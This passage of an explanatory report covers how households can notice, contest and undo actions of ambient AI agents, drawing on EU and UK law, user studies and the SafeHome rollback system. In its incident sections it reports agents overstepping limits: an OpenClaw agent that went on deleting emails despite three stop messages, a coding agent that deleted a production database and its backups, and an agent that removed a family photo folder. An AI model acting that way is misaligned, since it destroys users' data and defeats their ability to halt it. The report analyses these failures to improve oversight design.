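The best-known legal right of this kind is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

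The ban on automated decisions has exceptions for contract and consent, but a company that relies on either must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who clicks "I agree" therefore keeps the right to challenge a decision.

The human who intervenes can work for the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, so Article 22 doesn't itself provide an independent appeal. A person who wants one can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court, and either can order the controller to act.

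The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these rights broadly. Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Without this ruling, SCHUFA and the lender could each have said that the other made the decision.

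In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. An explanation like that would show the family that the calendar entry, not the hall sensor, had affected the result.

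The Court also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a good argument for outside review, because an independent body can examine evidence that the operator might have grounds for withholding from the family.

### Would the family's case qualify?

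The €10 contract shows that a decision can meet Article 22's threshold even when the sum involved is small. Still, most of what a home agent does would probably fall below it.

| Action | Legal effect? | Similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down the heating | No | Unlikely, unless the cold endangers someone frail or very young |
| Moved the delivery | Arguably, because it changes an order with the shop | Unlikely |
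| Told the neighbour the house is empty | Probably not | Arguable if it puts the family at risk, but hard to show before anything happens |

The law might therefore give the family a better claim over the groceries than over the message, although the message is harder to undo. The GDPR's right to correction may be more useful here, because it lets people ask a controller to correct inaccurate personal data, such as the agent's conclusion that the family had left, without showing that a decision was significant. A correction would not retract the message, but it could stop the agent from relying on the same conclusion again.

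It is also unclear who made the decision. A bank that refuses a loan is plainly deciding about someone else, whereas the home agent was acting for the family. The operator could argue that it only supplied a tool and that the parent decided when they turned on "manage grocery orders". The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, so if the parent made the decision, there may be no controller for the family to challenge. The regulation can still apply, however, to a company that provides the means for household processing.

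The family could cite the SCHUFA ruling in reply. If the operator's model inferred that the house was empty and everything else followed from that, the inference may itself be the decision, even though the parent's settings determined what happened next. But neither ruling involved a person's own agent, so a court could reasonably treat this case differently. One parent's consent also doesn't automatically cover the other parent, who may never have opened the app.

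In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The change would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not settle who decides when the agent belongs to the user.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation of some decisions that a deployer makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A deployer is an organisation or person using the system, except for personal, non-professional use. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

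The right to an explanation wouldn't help the family much. It covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, except those listed for critical infrastructure. An ordinary home agent is not on the list, and a parent using one at home doesn't count as a deployer. Even where the right applies, it doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision reversed.

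The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act made it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, also from a law firm, says the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main duties for high-risk systems, so it arguably already applies, but it depends on a category of systems whose rules start later. It is safer to assume that people can rely on it from December 2027 and that any earlier claim might face a dispute about timing.

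The amendments close off another way a home agent might have counted as high-risk. The amending regulation's definition of "safety components" excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, an exception that might cover heating control for someone vulnerable to cold. That could bring other duties under the Act, but not the right in Article 86, because Annex III would still not list the system.

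### The UK's newer rules

The UK's Article 22 used to be almost the same as the EU's, as the former text in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* shows. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

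For a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, the controller must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The family would like these safeguards, particularly being told, since they don't know about the message. But the safeguards still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and the human intervention is still "on the part of the controller". The Act also covers only decisions made by or for a controller, so the doubt about who decides remains.

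The phrase "meaningful human involvement" also creates a problem for agents that ask for approval before acting. If a parent taps "yes" on a prompt without reading it, the operator might argue that a human made the decision and that the safeguards therefore don't apply. A court might not count that tap as meaningful involvement, but the prompt could still make the decision harder to contest.

The UK government can change some of this without a new Act by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify which kinds of decision count as similarly significant. It could, for example, include any automated message telling someone outside the household that a home is empty. The family would then not have to show that this message had a serious effect.

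A less demanding route opened on 19 June 2026, when the complaints provisions of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect. Someone who thinks an organisation has broken data protection law can complain to it without showing that a decision was significant, and it must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. The organisation still hears the complaint first, but the person can then take it to the data protection regulator.

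### When an appeal costs more than the mistake

Formal appeals are too slow and expensive for most of what an ambient AI system does. A 30-day deadline for acknowledging a complaint is no use to a family that needs groceries on Saturday. If *q* is the chance of winning, *R* is the value of the remedy and *c* is what the complaint costs in time and money, complaining is worthwhile only if:

$$qR > c$$

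Suppose the mistake cost the family £5, a complaint has an 80% chance of succeeding, and making it would take an hour that they value at £15. The expected benefit is only £4, so a sensible person wouldn't complain. If the same fault affects 100,000 households, they lose £500,000 in total, and the operator may receive no formal complaints.

Supporters of appeal can answer that small claims need a different procedure. The simplest is an automatic remedy, which the operator provides whenever certain conditions are met, without the person having to argue for it. British telecoms has a similar scheme, run with the regulator, Ofcom. Since 2019, participating broadband and landline companies have automatically paid customers for missed engineer appointments and slow repairs.

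A home agent's operator could promise to restore the settings, cover any delivery charge and offer to send a correction if someone reports within two days that the agent wrongly guessed the house was empty. The family would not have to prove where they had been. Some people would make false claims, but the operator could limit its losses by capping payments and checking repeated claims. An independent body would still need to approve the terms and hear disputes when the operator refused to pay. A fixed payment also does not suit a mistaken message that the house is empty very well, since the harm could range from brief confusion to a burglary.

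People can also pool their complaints. If a case costs £200,000 and 100,000 households join, each pays £2. Joining might also take a minute of their time, worth 25p. With the same chance of winning £5, each household can expect £4 for a total cost of £2.25. The GDPR allows suitable non-profits to bring complaints on people's behalf, so the households would not have to organise the case themselves.

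Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study similarly wanted to settle their own cases individually, but thought a challenge to the AI system itself would be more feasible as a group. Comparing cases could also reveal errors that would look like bad luck in any single home. Group challenges work best when everyone has the same complaint, such as a misleading "always allow" button, and less well for a mistake specific to one household, such as one about a grandmother's trip to a lake house.

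For faults that affect many people slightly, a regulator may be more effective than either kind of appeal. It can investigate the operator and order a change to a default setting for everyone, including people who never complained. Moreira and colleagues recommend publishing how many complaints succeed and how often operators reverse decisions. If 2% of complaints about heating succeeded but 40% of those about messages did, a regulator would know to investigate messages first.

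But complaint figures leave out actions that nobody discovered. To find messages like the one to the family's neighbour, a regulator would have to sample the operator's records and ask the households whether they had been away.

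## Whether people find out in time

How much undo buttons, records and appeals protect the family depends on whether they notice an action, and how soon.

No published field study seems to have measured how many of an ambient system's mistakes a household notices. The closest evidence comes from incident reports and from laboratory studies of people checking an agent's work.

### What 695 incident reports show

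Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and found 950 possible agent failures. They checked each against the linked news reports, kept 695, and sorted those into 12 kinds of failure. They classed 453 of the incidents as low-autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed.

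All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels. Five of them concern whether people can find out about an action and do something about it:

| Kind of failure | What it means | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Failure undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
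| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed stop or handoff | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and doesn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The rows can't be added up, because one incident may involve several failures. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts describe reported cases, not how often failures occur, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The high-autonomy incidents mostly come from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The search also missed relevant records. In a sample of 280 that it had excluded, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed more than 200 in total.

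Even so, the 54 high-autonomy cases in the third row have a plausible explanation. A chatbot's wrong answer often has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may do all the damage itself. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, so an alert sent the moment it started would not have helped.

In the second row, by contrast, three-quarters of the incidents occurred at low autonomy. The databases contain only errors that somebody eventually found, so this doesn't mean people are better at spotting mistakes when an agent works alone. The consultancy Deloitte, for instance, gave the Australian government a report containing invented references, which an outside academic found after publication. A published report has readers who may check it, but no one reads a home agent's mistaken inference that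 a family goes away every weekend.

### A phone call from Seattle and a missing folder

The Portland couple whose Alexa sent out a recording of their conversation had Amazon devices in every room. According to the television station KIRO 7, which interviewed the wife in May 2018, one of her husband's employees called from Seattle and told them to unplug everything because someone was hacking them. The husband didn't believe the employee until he mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

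KPBS's *Amazon Echo Recorded And Sent Couple's Conversation* (2018) reports Amazon's explanation that the speaker misheard a word as "Alexa" and the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. Amazon said the speaker asked aloud who the message was for, took more of the conversation as a contact's name, asked aloud whether that was right, and heard a yes. But the wife said the device gave no audible warning.

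Spoken notice looks unreliable in both versions. If Amazon is right, the speaker announced twice what it was about to do, and the couple still learned of it from a man 176 miles away. The same mishearing also made the approval prompt fail, because the speaker accepted background talk as consent.

An Amazon engineer confirmed the wife's account from the company's logs, and KPBS reports that Alexa users could play back their recordings in the app. But the couple had no reason to look there until the employee called. They were lucky that the recording went to someone who knew them well enough to call, because a distant acquaintance might have deleted it in embarrassment.

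In the second case, in February 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He says he allowed it to delete temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats his account as an allegation.

Wang and colleagues include Davidov's case under limited visibility because he could not see which files the agent was removing until the folder was gone. The agent does appear to have told him afterward, though. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude says that its script deleted the photos folder after mistaking it for an empty one. This notice came too late to stop the deletion, but the photos could still be recovered. The command had bypassed the Trash, and ordinary recovery tools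 failed. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Apple support then pointed Davidov to a feature that keeps files removed from iCloud Drive for 30 days, and he began restoring the photos from there.

Few people open a folder of old photographs every month. If Claude had said nothing, Davidov's wife might not have looked for hers until the summer, long after Apple's copies had expired. The photographs would probably have been lost, even though the mistake and the undo window would have been the same.

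It would be risky to rely on this kind of self-reporting, though. Claude could report the deletion because it found out that the folder had not been empty. A home agent that wrongly treats the family as away will not report the error if it has not detected its mistake.

### Four ways to give notice

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists design choices drawn from 11 agents, interviews with eight practitioners and sessions with 20 users. These include whether the software keeps a history that users can review, how it reports its status and how easily people can discover errors. Designers also need to consider people who watch the agent work and people who have stepped away. Nobody is watching when an ambient system acts, so a live display of its actions is of little use.

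That leaves four main ways to tell the family what happened:

| Form of notice | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue where the effect occurs | The thermostat displays "Away, 15°" | Reaches anyone in the room, including people without the app | Somebody has to be there, and the effect has to be in the house |
| Immediate alert | A parent's phone buzzes at 6:42 pm | Leaves nearly all of the undo window | Interrupts, even when the action was right |
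| Periodic summary | A list arrives on Saturday morning | One interruption covers many actions | Some undo windows have already closed |
| Receipt from the other party | The shop emails to confirm Tuesday's delivery | Doesn't depend on the agent | The other party has to send one, and the right person has to see it |

The cue on the thermostat is the only one likely to reach a visiting grandmother. It does nothing about the message to the neighbour.

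Receipts deserve more attention from designers, who usually pay little attention to emails that other companies send. Annica Benning learned about her unwanted bikini from an order confirmation, and the employee's call to Portland served as an accidental receipt. Because a receipt comes from a separate system, people can use it to discover actions that the agent misreported or left out of its summary. However, an agent that tidies the family's inbox might file the shop's email before anyone reads it, so the operator should stop it from archiving messages about its own transactions. Where no receipt exists, the agent could create one by writing to the neighbour in a group chat that includes both parents. The parents would then see the message when the neighbour does, and could correct it there.

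### Reading a notice and missing the mistake

People can be notified in time and still not see that anything is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect.

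In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts of everyday habits. One person rarely checked what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Another checked its work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. If the family behaved the same way, they would investigate a cold kitchen but not a line in a summary about a message that arrived safely.

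More detail does not necessarily help people notice errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once with a web agent, which listed its steps as it went. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result. In one of these, a participant was ordering pizza with extras. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

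The researchers then compared three kinds of summary with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. In a third study, also with 12 people, a new interface set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. With groups this small, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected.

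Professional developers don't review everything their agents do either. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents before, during and after the work, by setting limits, planning with the agent, watching it and reviewing the results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), summarising interviews with 17 developers, apparently the same ones, says they described using spot-checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

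All these people had asked for the work and had some reason to check it. A parent who asked for nothing has less reason to read a summary, and there seem to be no published figures on how often people at home open an agent's activity log. But the parent is better placed to notice a mistake about whether the family is at home, because they already know the answer, while the participants had to read code or search websites to find a mistake.

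A notice should state the assumption behind the system's action. People might not question "Groceries moved to Tuesday", since the shop could have had its reasons. "You're away this weekend, so I moved the groceries to Tuesday" lets someone who will be home reject the false assumption at once. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works in a home, but it would take an operator almost no effort to try.

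### When an interruption is worth it

Sending an alert after every action could solve the problem of late notice, but each alert also interrupts the person who receives it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reviews research on the timing of notifications, which finds that interruptions do the least harm at natural breaks in a task and more harm the busier the person is.

Some interruptions have large effects. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. It also cites a 65-person study of programming assistants in which 90% preferred one that adapted to what they were doing, compared with 47% for a version that was always present. A parent making dinner probably recovers from a buzzing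 phone much faster than a programmer does. But the parent may also get alerts from dozens of other apps, and a parent who swipes them all away will miss the one about what the AI did.

The illustrative values from earlier sections give a rough idea of the trade-off. An interruption costs 2, and a wrong action does harm of 40, or 10 if somebody undoes it, so undoing it saves 30. Suppose that people always catch a mistake when they are told about it in time. An immediate alert is then better than silence when the chance of a mistake, 1 − *p*, satisfies:

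$$30(1-p) > 2$$

In this case, an alert is worthwhile only if the agent's mistake rate is above about 6.7%. If the agent is right 95% of the time, each alert prevents 1.5 units of harm on average but adds 2, so the family would be better off without it. Correcting the message to the neighbour reduces the harm from 400 to 300, so an alert about that message is worthwhile at any mistake rate above 2%.

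A summary looks much better than either alerts or silence. If it covers ten ordinary actions with a mistake rate of 5%, it saves 15 on average and interrupts the family once, which subtracts 2. The net gain is 13, but only if the family can still undo all ten actions when they read the summary.

### Why notice and undo have to match

Suppose a summary of an agent's actions arrives once a day, and the actions are spread evenly over the 24 hours before it. If each action can be undone for 30 minutes, only those from the last half-hour, or about 2% (0.5 ÷ 24), can still be undone when the summary arrives. With a 24-hour undo window, all of them can.

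People don't always read a summary when it arrives, though. Let *W* be the undo window, *T* the time between summaries and *r* the delay before somebody reads one, all in hours. The share of actions that can still be undone is:

$$\frac{W - r}{T}$$

If the result is below 0, nothing can be undone, and if it is above 1, everything can.

| Undo window | Still open if read on arrival | Still open if read 8 hours later |
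|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 67% |
| 32 hours | 100% | 100% |

For people to be able to challenge or reverse every action they read about, the window must last at least as long as the time between summaries plus the longest likely delay in reading one. With a 24-hour window and a daily summary, a parent who reads the summary after work has already lost a third of the window.

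A short undo window also makes the summary a net loss. With 30-minute windows, the ten-action summary saves about 0.3 instead of 15. After counting the interruption, the family is worse off by 1.7 than if nobody had told them anything, even though they have both a notice and an undo button.

In practice, actions tend to bunch together in time, so when a summary arrives matters as well as how often. The home agent moved the delivery at 6:42 on Friday evening. A summary at 7 pm would leave 12 minutes of a 30-minute window. A summary at 8 the next morning would arrive more than 13 hours after the change, and two hours before the groceries were originally due. An operator could schedule the summary just after the agent's busiest period, or send it early whenever a window is about to close.

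An undo window is more reliable if it starts when somebody opens the notice instead of when the agent acts. The software could keep deleted files or old settings until a parent has seen the change. It can't make the shop hold a delivery slot, so when a reversal depends on an outsider, the operator has to send the notice early enough for somebody to act before the outsider's deadline.

Even a well-matched undo window helps only if people see the mistake and recognise it. Suppose half of all mistakes appear in a summary that somebody reads, readers recognise 60% of those as mistakes, and 67% of the recognised mistakes can still be undone. Then people repair only 20% of mistakes (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67). Under the earlier decision rule, this lowers the confidence the system needs to act without asking only from 0.95 to 0.94. An operator who cites an undo button as a reason for the system to ask fewer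 questions should therefore be able to show how often people use it in time.

### What a field trial would measure

Operators could partly measure whether people find out in time from data they probably already have, such as how many people open the activity log and how long after an action they reverse it. But those figures cover only the mistakes that people caught. To study the mistakes people miss, researchers need to know of mistakes that the household doesn't, and the simplest way is to introduce some deliberately.

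A trial could recruit a few hundred households that agree in advance to occasional, harmless errors without knowing when they will happen. The agent might turn the heating down by one degree, move a reminder by a day, or list a message in its summary that actually went to the research team. The researchers would randomly assign each home to one of the four forms of notice. They would record how many planted errors people reported, how long this took, and how often they complained about correct actions. The complaints about correct actions matter because a form of notice could also lead people to report many errors by making them suspicious of everything.

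The trial would need to run for months. Kaur and colleagues call for long studies in everyday settings because the effects of repeated interventions may appear only over time, and people are likely to pay less attention to summaries as the novelty wears off. People who expect errors will also check more carefully than usual, at least at first, so the results would probably overstate how much an ordinary family notices.

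Planted errors would also let researchers estimate how many real errors nobody reports. If households notice 30 of 100 planted errors and report 12 real ones, the agent probably made about 40 real errors, of which 28 escaped notice. The estimate depends on planted errors being as easy to spot as real ones, so researchers would have to calculate it separately for each type of action.

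## Objecting and reversing without a screen

A person who notices an action in time still needs a way to tell the system they object. An app can offer a button for this, but many ambient systems run without an app open, and some of the people they affect have never installed one.

### Three stop messages and an unplugged speaker

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose inbox came up earlier, described losing control of her OpenClaw agent, which ran on a Mac mini and which she messaged from her phone. The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, Goldman (2026) reports. She then asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to save space, and said her instruction had been lost in the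 process.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed every process on the host computer.

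It is less clear how much she lost. Wang and colleagues say the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. One command in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

The other failure happened in Pinneberg, near Hamburg, in 2017. Oliver Haberstroh's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at 1:50 am, while he was out. The Register's *Alexa, please cause the cops to raid my home* (2017) reports that his neighbours banged on the door and then called the police. Officers broke in, unplugged the speaker and changed the lock, according to PYMNTS's *What Happened When Alexa Partied A Little Too Hard*. Amazon told the press that the speaker had not malfunctioned. The Independent quotes its explanation that the customer's own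 music app had activated the speaker remotely.

Wang and colleagues write that Haberstroh could not use his phone to stop the music. The press reports don't mention him trying, and PYMNTS suggests that he learned of the noise when he got home. If so, the neighbours knew about the problem but couldn't control the speaker, and Haberstroh, who had the controls, didn't know about it.

### A stop that does not depend on the agent

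OpenClaw's documents suggest why Yue's messages failed. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that end a run. The current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists "stop don't do anything". Together, these phrases cover all three of Yue's commands. The notes don't mention her, but the software apparently had not recognised her words as stop commands and had passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. The notes describe an expansion of an existing list, so a shorter phrase, perhaps just "stop", might have worked that evening.

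In OpenClaw, a recognised stop phrase aborts the run. By default, any other message sent during a run only guides it, starting at the next "model boundary", presumably the next time the software calls the model. If the model has just started a command that loops through an inbox, the loop may finish before the model receives the objection. Once received, the objection works only if the model complies.

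A stop request should therefore go to software outside the model that the agent does not control, and that software should cancel the current command and block new ones. OpenClaw partly does this now. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, a separate program called the Gateway handles commands that start with a slash. But to end a background process, the help page tells users to ask the agent to kill it, which is no use if the agent itself has gone wrong.

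Wang and colleagues found 81 incidents in which users could not easily pause, redirect or limit an agent, 45 at low autonomy and 36 at high autonomy. People who regained control generally did so outside the agent's own interface, for example through a second device or an administrator. In one case, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

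OpenClaw still requires the stop phrase to be a message of its own, so "stop deleting my emails" would not count. Strict matching prevents accidents, such as a message about a bus stop ending an hour's work, but missing a real request to stop is worse than pausing unnecessarily. Suppose an unnecessary pause does 2 units of harm to the user and a missed stop does 40, in the same illustrative units as before. Horvitz's threshold is then 2 ÷ 42, so the software should pause whenever there is more than about a 5% chance that the person means "stop". A pause is also easier to recover from than an abort, because the agent can resume if the person meant something else.

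Stopping also doesn't undo anything, and it can leave a task half finished. If an agent closes the windows and someone stops it before it switches on the air conditioning, the house overheats. The stop should take effect immediately, and the system should then report what it has and hasn't done.

### Working out what "that" means

On a screen, people can point to the action they want to reverse. Someone who says "undo that" aloud may never have seen a list of actions and may know only that something is wrong.

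Suppose a parent says it in the kitchen at 8:15 on Friday evening. The home agent has done four things:

| Time | Action | Could the parent notice it in the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:40 pm | Turned the heating down | Yes, the room is cold |
| 6:42 pm | Moved the grocery delivery | Only from the shop's email |
| 6:45 pm | Told the neighbour the house is empty | No |
| 8:10 pm | Switched on the porch light | No |

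An undo command that worked like a word processor's would reverse the latest change, which here is the porch light. A search by place and effect would find the heating. But if the parent has just read the shop's email, "that" means the delivery. The system can't determine with certainty which one the parent means, so it has to state its best match and let the parent correct it.

How it does this should depend on the harm from a wrong match. For the heating, it can act and then report it by saying, "I've set the heating back to 20." If the parent meant the groceries, they can say so, and a warm kitchen will have done no harm. For the delivery, it should ask first, because a mistaken reversal could lose the Tuesday slot as well. The question should name the change, as in "Shall I move the groceries back to Saturday morning?", because the parent doesn't know what "Undo the last action?" would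 refer to.

The search must also be able to return no match. If the kitchen is cold because the boiler has broken, the agent should tell the parent that it changed nothing there. A system that always picks the nearest match would reverse an unrelated action, leaving the family with another change nobody asked for as well as a broken boiler.

### Removing one action from the middle

By the time the system has identified which action to reverse, other changes may already depend on it. Restoring an earlier snapshot would erase those changes too, so the system needs selective undo, which removes one action and keeps what came later.

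*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this across household devices. The software runs on a hub in the home and manages routines, which are sequences of commands such as closing a window and then turning on the air conditioning. It keeps an ordered list, for each device, of the routines that use the device and the state each one sets. If a routine fails partway through, SafeHome checks every device the routine used. It restores each one to its state just before the failed routine, unless another routine has used that device since.

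Suppose a routine for an empty house turned off a lamp and closed the blinds, and a daughter's reading routine then opened the blinds. Cancelling the first routine turns the lamp back on and leaves the blinds open.

Reversing an action is harder when a later action relied on it without changing the same device. For example, one routine may switch on a light, and another may run only if that light is on. SafeHome prevents part of this problem by making the second routine wait if the first is unfinished and might still roll back. This does not help when people want to reverse a routine hours later. SafeHome removes a routine's entries from its lists when the routine finishes, so a system that accepts late objections would have to keep those entries for as long as reversal is possible.

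The grocery delivery raises the same difficulty. After moving it from Saturday to Tuesday, the agent might also move a reminder to unpack the shopping, and the daughter might add party food to the Tuesday order. If the delivery goes back to Saturday, the reminder should move back too, because the agent moved it only to match the delivery. The daughter added the party food herself, so the system should ask her when she wants it.

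SafeHome rolls back when a device fails, but a resident cannot trigger a rollback by objecting. Ahsan and colleagues list letting users interrupt the system as future work. When a command cannot be physically undone, such as running a sprinkler for 15 minutes, SafeHome returns the device to its earlier state, but the lawn stays wet. As described, its lists also contain only commands that go through SafeHome, so if someone turned a lamp off by hand, a rollback might turn it on again.

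Tests of SafeHome suggest that keeping track of devices need not make a home slow to respond. The researchers ran the software in emulation, using scenarios based partly on records from three homes. In one scenario, four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. The most flexible version of SafeHome was about as fast as a system with no coordination, although it was 23% slower at the median in a simulated factory. That version always left the devices in a state that running the routines one at a time could have produced. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, scheduling a ten-command routine took about a millisecond.

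### Finding out which automation ran

The same lists could help residents diagnose faults. Ahsan and colleagues give the example of a robotic rubbish bin that leaves through the garage at 11 pm on Mondays. If someone starts a bedtime routine at the same time, the routine's last command may close the garage door on the bin. Both routines issue the commands their owner chose, so checking either one alone reveals no mistake.

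On real smart devices, Ahsan and colleagues started a routine to turn everything on and, shortly afterwards, another to turn everything off. Some runs ended with a mix of devices on and off.

A resident who asks why the garage is shut needs to hear the last few commands sent to the door, in order, and which routine sent each: "The bin routine opened it at 11:00, and the bedtime routine closed it at 11:01." This is short enough to follow by ear, unlike a full log. It also lets the resident see that the fix is to stop the two routines from overlapping. Someone who heard only about the bedtime routine might delete it and leave the garage open every night.

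### Speech, switches, texts and calls

No single way of objecting suits every action or every person:

| Means | Advantage | Limitation | Who may be unable to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Needs no phone and no free hands | Fails in noise or out of earshot | People who can't speak clearly or hear the reply |
| Physical switch | Works for anyone present, even if the internet is down | Controls only its own device | People who can't find or reach it |
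| Reply to a text message | Can identify the exact action, from anywhere | Somebody has to receive the message and read it | People who can't read or type without assistance |
| Phone call | Allows explanation and questions | Slow, and the line may be closed | People who can't hear or speak, without a relay service |

Speech is the most convenient way to object, but a speaker playing at full volume may not detect "stop" over its own music. The Portland speaker had the opposite problem when it treated background talk as consent. Misheard speech does less harm when it stops an action than when it starts one, so a system can accept an unclear command to stop but require a clear one to start.

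A physical switch is the best way to control anything in the room, provided that it always takes precedence over the agent. Pressing it should physically interrupt the device or at least override every later command from the agent. A heating dial doesn't give people control if the agent can turn the heating down again two minutes later. A switch is also the only control that many visitors will understand without instructions.

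People who object by replying to a text message don't have to specify which action they mean, because the message already described it. The text could read, "Groceries moved to Tuesday because you're away. Reply UNDO to move them back." If several such messages arrive together, each should have its own code, since a phone may not show which one a reply answers. The software should also accept replies in ordinary words, such as "no, we're home."

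If a home agent has moved a grocery delivery from Saturday, a person can reply to the shop's receipt, and the shop can restore the delivery even if the agent is broken. The agent may then move it again, so it should treat a change by the shop as a sign that somebody has objected. Phoning the shop also works when the agent is broken, and the person who answers can look for another slot if the original one has gone. Calling the agent's operator makes more sense when the agent won't stop, as long as the staff can halt it remotely.

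### Effects that lapse unless someone confirms them

All of these depend on somebody objecting, but an effect can also be set to lapse unless a person confirms it. For example, an agent might turn the heating down for six hours and tell the family. The setting stays if someone confirms that they are away, and the thermostat returns to its earlier schedule if nobody replies.

Unlike an approval prompt or a delay, a lapse lets the action take effect immediately but reverses it if nobody responds. This corrects even mistakes that a family never notices, which an undo button cannot do.

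SafeHome similarly limits how long one routine can lend a device to another. The limit is the expected duration plus 10%. If the borrowing routine hasn't finished by then, SafeHome takes the device back and cancels that routine. This stops a stuck routine from holding a device indefinitely, but SafeHome doesn't ask a resident to confirm anything.

The right length depends on how sure the system is. Suppose turning the heating down for a weekend is worth 10 if the family is away, and does harm of 3 an hour if they are at home and nobody corrects it. Suppose also that people who are away don't always confirm in time, and that if the setting lapses they lose the whole benefit. With these invented response rates, the expected values are:

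| Setting lapses after | Away families who confirm in time | Value if the system is 95% sure | Value if it is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 hours | 80% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 hours | 90% | 6.8 | 0 |
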